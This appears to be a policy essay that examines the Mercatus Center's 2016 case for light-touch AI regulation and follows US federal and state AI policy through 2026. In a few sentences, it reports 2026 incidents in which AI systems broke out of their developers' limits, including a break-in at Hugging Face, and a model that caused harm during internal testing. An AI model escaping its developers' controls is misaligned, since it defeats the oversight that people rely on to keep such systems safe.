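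AI differs from the early internet mainly in harm and responsibility. An early website could defraud or defame people, but it mostly gave them something to read or buy. An AI system may drive a car or operate a computer by itself. Section 230 protects companies from liability for content that others provide, but it probably does not cover answers written by a company's own model. The most capable models also cost far more to develop than early websites did, so a few companies make choices that affect everyone who builds on their work.

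The internet's history offers mixed evidence on whether government can deal with problems later. In their 2018 paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 91 per cent of respondents felt they had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information, and 66 per cent considered existing privacy laws insufficient. These results suggest that, in the public's eyes, twenty years of waiting had left a major problem unsolved, though they don't prove that stricter rules in 1996 would have been better.

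### The forecast of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion

The comment's only figure for the benefits of AI comes from *Global Economic Impacts Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Chen, Christensen and colleagues at Analysis Group. Facebook paid for the study, according to its first footnote. Thierer and Castillo named Analysis Group but not Facebook, although the 2017 paper names Facebook in a note. Facebook had its own AI laboratory and an obvious interest in a large estimate. White House officials would have wanted to know about the funding, even though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

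Chen and colleagues began with investment, using an earlier finding that a dollar of business research adds $1.99 to economic output and a dollar of venture capital adds $3.33. This gave a total of $359.6 billion to $773.2 billion over ten years, which they considered too low.

They then estimated what AI would add to the economy if it performed like an earlier technology. They took published estimates of how much each technology had contributed to annual growth, multiplied them by projected gross domestic product (GDP) for each year from 2016 to 2025, and added up the results. For some estimates they also had to assume how fast AI would spread, so they assumed it would spread as the older technology had. Broadband, for example, went from almost no subscriptions to about 20 per 100 people in developed countries between 1997 and 2007.

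| Earlier technology | Implied effect of AI | Same method with world GDP | Judgement of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, lowest estimate | $1.49 trillion | $2.32 trillion | Reasonable |
| Industrial robots | $2.23 trillion | $3.48 trillion | Reasonable |
| Mobile phones, lower estimate | $2.95 trillion | $2.95 trillion | Reasonable |
| Mobile phones, higher estimate | $4.24 trillion | $4.24 trillion | Too optimistic |
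| All information technology | $4.78 trillion | $7.46 trillion | Too optimistic |
| Broadband, highest estimate | $5.89 trillion | $9.41 trillion | Too optimistic |

The two ends of the headline range are not directly comparable, because the broadband figure covers only high-income countries while the mobile-phone figure covers the world. Using world GDP throughout would give a range of $2.32 trillion to $3.48 trillion. The choice of benchmarks was also somewhat circular, since Chen and colleagues favoured these three partly for falling between totals already judged too low and too high.

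More seriously, Chen and colleagues seem to have ignored that the gains accumulate. If AI adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth every year, output is 0.25 per cent higher in the first year, about 0.5 per cent higher in the second and about 2.5 per cent higher in the tenth. They counted roughly 0.25 per cent in every year, so their $1.49 trillion is close to the extra output in 2025 alone. On the same assumptions, the gains over all ten years would come to about $8 trillion.

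### What ten years can show about the forecast

The forecast period ended in 2025, but the result is hard to check because nobody can observe what output would have been without AI. Chen and colleagues also defined AI broadly enough to include targeted advertising and voice assistants. An estimate of what chatbots and other generative AI added in 2025 or 2026 would cover a narrower technology over a shorter time. Company revenues are easier to count, but they leave out benefits to users and include sales that only replace those of older products. Spending on data centres raises GDP immediately, even if the AI they run never proves useful.

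Investment can be compared more directly. In their more optimistic scenario, Chen and colleagues projected that venture capital for AI firms would rise to about $5 billion in 2024 and total roughly $35 billion over the decade from 2015. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025. Investment has clearly exceeded the scenario, though this does not yet show that anyone else has benefited.

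Much larger forecasts soon followed. *Assessing the Economic impact of Artificial Intelligence*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, estimates that by 2030 AI could add up to about $9 trillion to global GDP by automating labour and up to about $6 trillion through new products and services, before subtracting the harms and the costs of transition. Thierer and colleagues were not very careful with such numbers. They wrote that revenue from AI in healthcare would grow about ten-thousandfold, from $633.8 million in 2014 to more than $6.6 trillion in 2021, where "trillion" is almost certainly a slip for "billion".

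Thierer and Castillo added that the benefits "could be greater still" under less strict assumptions. They left out the lower estimate and Chen and colleagues' warning that a single accurate figure is difficult, if not impossible, to calculate. More importantly, the study does not estimate how any regulation would change the total. Large potential benefits are a good reason to avoid needless delay and also to prevent an accident that would turn the public against the technology.

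### Dangerous AI as fiction

Thierer and Castillo dismissed killer robots as "just that: fictional". The 2017 paper repeats the passage, but its authors acknowledge that some experts had made doomsday predictions "more tethered in reality", and cite *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They consider even human-level AI by no means inevitable.

The comment also predicted that most AI of the next few decades would "likely remain weak and highly specialized". Its examples were a trading program that cannot find the best route through rush-hour traffic or suggest three Chinese restaurants, and Apple's assistant Siri, which cannot trade gold. It defined a "stronger" system as one that might perform competently in several different fields.

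By that definition, stronger AI arrived within six years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, discuss a diagnosis, plan a journey and suggest restaurants. The prediction was wrong about the systems that now matter most for policy, though it may still hold by number of systems, since spam filters and other specialised programs are everywhere. Many AI researchers also expected slower progress. The mistake is especially awkward for this argument because Thierer and his co-authors criticised regulators for overconfidence about the future, then relied on a forecast of their own.

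The serious version of the worry in 2016 was that AI systems could break out of the limits their developers set. This has since happened in the 2026 incidents that LawAI describes, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody died and the incidents were much less dramatic than those in Hollywood films.

### What depends on AI staying narrow

Thierer and colleagues wanted to keep rules for dangerous applications away from harmless ones, so they distinguished a search engine's poor answer, which its developer can quickly correct, from an error that may kill someone or send them to prison. This distinction is easy enough to apply when each system has one job. A general-purpose model may both help with homework and advise on a drug dose, and its developer cannot know in advance how customers will use it. Regulators can still write separate rules for hospitals and schools, but those rules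 may not apply to the company that made the model.

Their optimism about jobs also depends partly on AI being narrow. They argued from history that displaced workers would find new work, and observed that computers were good at making car parts but bad at performing in musicals or putting hospital patients at ease. That historical pattern will continue only if people keep an advantage in enough kinds of work, which is less certain when one system can learn many of them. Unlike the comment, the 2017 paper discusses aid for displaced workers, a larger tax credit for low earners and a universal basic income.

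The complaint that agencies are slow does not depend on any view of AI's future. If anything, rapid progress strengthens that complaint, though it also leaves a slow government less time to respond once a harm appears.

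## The light-touch position in US policy since 2016

### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council published its report on 12 October 2016, less than three months after the request for information closed. The council's position on regulation was fairly close to Thierer and Castillo's. Where existing rules already covered a risk, it wanted policymakers to start by asking whether those rules were adequate. If a new rule threatened to slow useful products, they should look for ways to lower its cost without reducing safety or fairness. The council also reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI "would be inadvisable at this time".

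They took a similar view of the technology. They judged general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, to be at least decades away. Worries about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy", they wrote, because government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. That is reasonable for research funding but less convincing for legal powers, since a power to stop a dangerous project is worth much more if the danger is real.

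The two documents differ most on the burden of proof. The council's officials placed it on developers, writing that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they have "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. They proposed no general law to enforce this, but they wrote approvingly of a similar rule for small drones. Since August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration had allowed commercial flights by licensed operators in daylight, below 400 feet and within the operator's sight, but not over people. It planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated. Under permissionless innovation, the agency would have had to justify a ban on flights over people before imposing it.

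The officials also proposed a different remedy for regulators' ignorance. They recommended that agencies hire senior staff who understood the technology, and that the government spend more on basic research and regularly monitor progress in AI. Their discussion of safety quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the government's workshops.

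The report's reference list doesn't include Mercatus or Thierer, but a footnote on autonomous weapons cites two other replies to the request, from the AI company DeepMind and Human Rights Watch.

On the day the report appeared, *Wired* published an interview with President Obama and Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. Obama said that early in a technology's development "a thousand flowers should bloom" and that government should keep a relatively light touch while investing heavily in research. He expected government to become more involved as the technology matured, so that the rules reflected broadly shared values and did not put some groups at a disadvantage. Thierer and his co-authors also wrote in 2017 that AI was at a "nascent stage", but they did not say how to tell when that stage had ended.

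### What the 2017 paper left for government to do

The 2016 comment gave government few things to do. Thierer and colleagues added some by adopting a ten-point checklist that Thierer and Michael Wilt had published in March 2016 for new technologies in general. Six of the points cover immunity for intermediaries and familiar remedies, ranging from existing law to narrow new laws for the hardest problems. The other four ask policymakers to make permissionless innovation the default and defend it, remove barriers to entry, protect free expression, and keep checking that the benefits of policies exceed their costs.

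Only the point about narrow new laws clearly calls for new restrictions. The cost-benefit check could in principle lead to more, because leaving something unregulated also has costs, but the 2017 paper applies the check mainly to regulation.

Thierer and colleagues kept the comment's exemption for low-risk AI and proposed that officials study riskier uses, such as experimental medical ones, to decide what oversight suits them. To make this possible, they wanted a White House subcommittee to work with industry and academic researchers to classify AI technologies. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with their doubts about prediction. Someone has to forecast which uses are low-risk before the harms appear, though this is easier than the forecasting a licensing decision requires.

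They were readier to accept oversight when the state used AI. They wrote that software used to predict crime or inform criminal sentences raises particular concerns about civil liberties, and that more public accountability is "perhaps appropriate". They reasoned that citizens should be able to scrutinise any government contractor, whatever its product. In 2016 the council's officials had been more specific, asking federal agencies to test such systems for accuracy and fairness and to review the terms of grants that pay for them in states and cities.

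### Soft law and the problem of enforcement

For most other uses that needed oversight, Thierer and colleagues preferred soft law negotiated among companies, academics, campaigners and officials. The examples in the 2017 paper include codes for online advertising and connected devices, the ethics codes of engineering societies, and a 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots. To keep these efforts consistent, the authors suggested coordinating committees, an idea they took from the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. Each committee would monitor a technology and recommend solutions but have no regulatory powers.

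Critics object mainly that nobody can enforce a voluntary code against a company that declines to adopt it. Companies can also hold out for a weak code. In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out of Commerce Department talks on facial recognition because industry representatives would not agree that companies should generally get people's consent before identifying them. The remaining participants agreed on guidelines a year later.

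Thierer (2024) gave the best available reply in *White House Overreach on AI*, testimony to a House subcommittee, arguing that soft law works alongside existing law. Agencies can already recall dangerous products and enforce the laws on civil rights and on unfair and deceptive practices. A company that publicly adopts a code and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act on that. These powers help when a company has made a promise or the harm is already illegal, but they do little about a new kind of risk from a company that has promised nothing.

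Thierer and his co-authors feared instead that an agency might use threats to extract "voluntary" commitments that Congress never authorised, or that the strongest firms might dominate the talks. They conceded that such capture could be harder to see and reverse than capture of an ordinary regulator.

### The 2020 guidance to federal agencies

The federal document closest to the Mercatus position is the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), issued at the end of President Trump's first term. In it, the office's director, Russell Vought, told agencies to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. He listed alternatives, including voluntary frameworks, pilot programmes and waivers from existing rules, and noted that an agency might reasonably do nothing. He also told agencies to compare an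 AI system with whatever it would replace. If the system lowers the overall risk, regulations "presumably should permit" it. Thierer and Watney had made the same argument for driverless cars.

Vought rejected precaution by name, but only an extreme form in which agencies hold AI to "an impossibly high standard" and society loses AI's benefits. Few people would defend that form, and his guidance leaves room for milder precautions. He told agencies to consider discrimination, disclosure and the distribution of costs and benefits. He even described targeted conformity assessment, a check that a product meets set requirements, as essential to a flexible approach. Such a check could happen before sale, depending on its design.

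The Brookings commentary *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* describes the final guidance as well reasoned and reasonable in scope, but cites "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation.

Vought's guidance covered only "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, so it was a poor fit for the general-purpose models that followed within two years. It also excluded the government's own use of AI, where Thierer and colleagues had been most willing to accept scrutiny. Trump issued a separate order on federal agencies' use in December 2020, but it did not cover most American police, who work for states, counties and cities.

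### Thierer's campaign for a national framework

Thierer moved from Mercatus to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, in 2022. He soon aimed his criticism mainly at President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Thierer told the subcommittee that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into a means of restricting it, and that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

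The legal complaint was serious because Congress had not passed a law on AI safety testing. The slogan was less fair, since the order required developers to report their test results but did not require a licence or approval to release a model.

In the same testimony, Thierer asked Congress for a flexible framework based on risk, reliance on existing agencies, and freedom for developers to proceed. He estimated that the government already had 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments, and he wanted to try using those departments before anyone created a new one. He also argued that regulators should judge what AI systems do, not how developers build them. That principle works best for finished products and gives little guidance about a model that causes harm during a company's internal testing, as happened in 2026.

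His fourth request, which was new, was for Congress to pre-empt, or override, state and local AI laws, because he thought they were creating a patchwork of conflicting requirements. The ten-point checklist does not mention the states, but by 2024 they were producing most of the country's proposals for AI regulation. Light federal regulation would do little for a developer who still had to comply with California's rules.

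Thierer pointed out that a later president could undo Biden's order "with the stroke of a pen". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Two more requests for information

OSTP asked the public about AI again in February 2025, this time to inform an "AI Action Plan". It received more than 10,000 replies, compared with 161 in 2016.

OpenAI's reply was the most prominent on the light-touch side. The company asked for a strategy to protect the "freedom to innovate" and proposed that AI developers work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. OpenAI would clearly benefit from this arrangement. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, called for mandatory off-switches on advanced systems and a moratorium on AI that might escape human control. In 2016, when the technology was less advanced, the group had focused on funding for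 safety research.

The administration published its plan in July 2025, and in September OSTP issued another request, asking which federal rules unnecessarily hinder the development or use of AI. The 2016 notice had invited views on law and governance in general. The new request was based on the assumption that some rules were a problem, so it was well suited to collecting complaints about regulation but not to finding gaps in protection.

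### The attempt to suspend state laws

In May 2024 Thierer published an essay at R Street proposing a "learning period moratorium", during which governments would hold back from new AI regulation. A year later, a large budget bill from House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Thierer testified in favour of the idea on 21 May 2025, and the House passed the bill the next day.

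Supporters said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that small companies could not keep up with 50 sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, replied that Congress was offering nothing in place of the laws it would suspend, some of which protected children or stopped people from faking a musician's voice. Senators tried to save the measure by tying it to broadband funding and then by negotiating a shorter pause, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

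The moratorium partly conflicts with the Mercatus argument. Thierer and Castillo held that nobody knows in advance which approach will work and that people learn by experiment. States that try different laws are running experiments of this kind, and a ten-year ban would have ended many of them before anyone saw the results. The best defense of the moratorium is that a state's experiment also burdens people outside the state. A developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so one large state may in effect set the rule for everybody.

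In December 2025 Trump then acted without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and make some broadband funding depend on a state's AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends largely on judges and on how much states want the money. Thierer's objection to Biden's order also applies to this one, because the next president can withdraw it.

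### Congress and the White House in 2026

The proposals that followed in Congress paired pre-emption with new duties for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would pre-empt state laws for three years instead of ten. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the pre-emption would cover only state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

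By September, there were dozens of bills in Congress to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The sharpest break with the Mercatus position was in the Senate. Negotiators there wanted to override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Thierer had long asked for a single national policy, but he wanted it to rule out the kind of ex ante power that the Senate proposal included.

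Trump's own position is unclear. In early November 2026, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The statements are compatible if he means voluntary or very light guardrails, but they are hard to reconcile with a government veto over new models.

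The same month, Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading laboratories and government power to block risky training in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposed a general pause but wanted laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training goes further than Tutt's "FDA for algorithms", which would have acted before sale.

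Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Thierer and Chilson had made the same objection to AI licensing in 2023. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic would probably help to shape rules for a market where it is a leader. But the duties Amodei listed would fall on the frontier laboratories, including his own, and most would not apply to small companies.

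### How much of this came from Mercatus

There is little evidence that the 2016 comment itself influenced policy. The government's report that autumn did not cite it, and dozens of other respondents had given similar advice. Not all of those respondents were independent of one another. Hagemann, whose reply most resembled the comment, had worked with Thierer on a 2015 law review article about driverless cars that Thierer and colleagues cite.

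Much of the later resemblance probably comes from shared sources. Thierer built his case on the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy, which officials of both parties already knew. The Office of Management and Budget relied on an executive order Clinton signed in 1993 when it told agencies to weigh costs against benefits. Thierer also took ideas from Congress. In his 2024 testimony, he credited Obernolte with the principle that regulation should focus on outcomes, two years before Obernolte released his draft bill.

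The evidence of influence is stronger for the moratorium. Thierer published the proposal a year before the House adopted a version of it, and he spoke for it in Congress. But AI companies were lobbying for relief from state laws at the time, and Congress had used a moratorium in 1998 to stop states from taxing internet access. Thierer's essay may have given lawmakers a design for something they already wanted.

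Mercatus's most direct connection to federal AI policy is Dean Ball, who was a research fellow there until April 2025, when he joined OSTP and became the main staff author of the AI Action Plan. His views differed in part from those in the 2016 comment. In a paper published in April 2025, he proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers of the most advanced AI. Certification would be voluntary, and certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Scherer's 2016 plan, which Thierer and Castillo had opposed, also offered developers lighter liability in return for optional certification.
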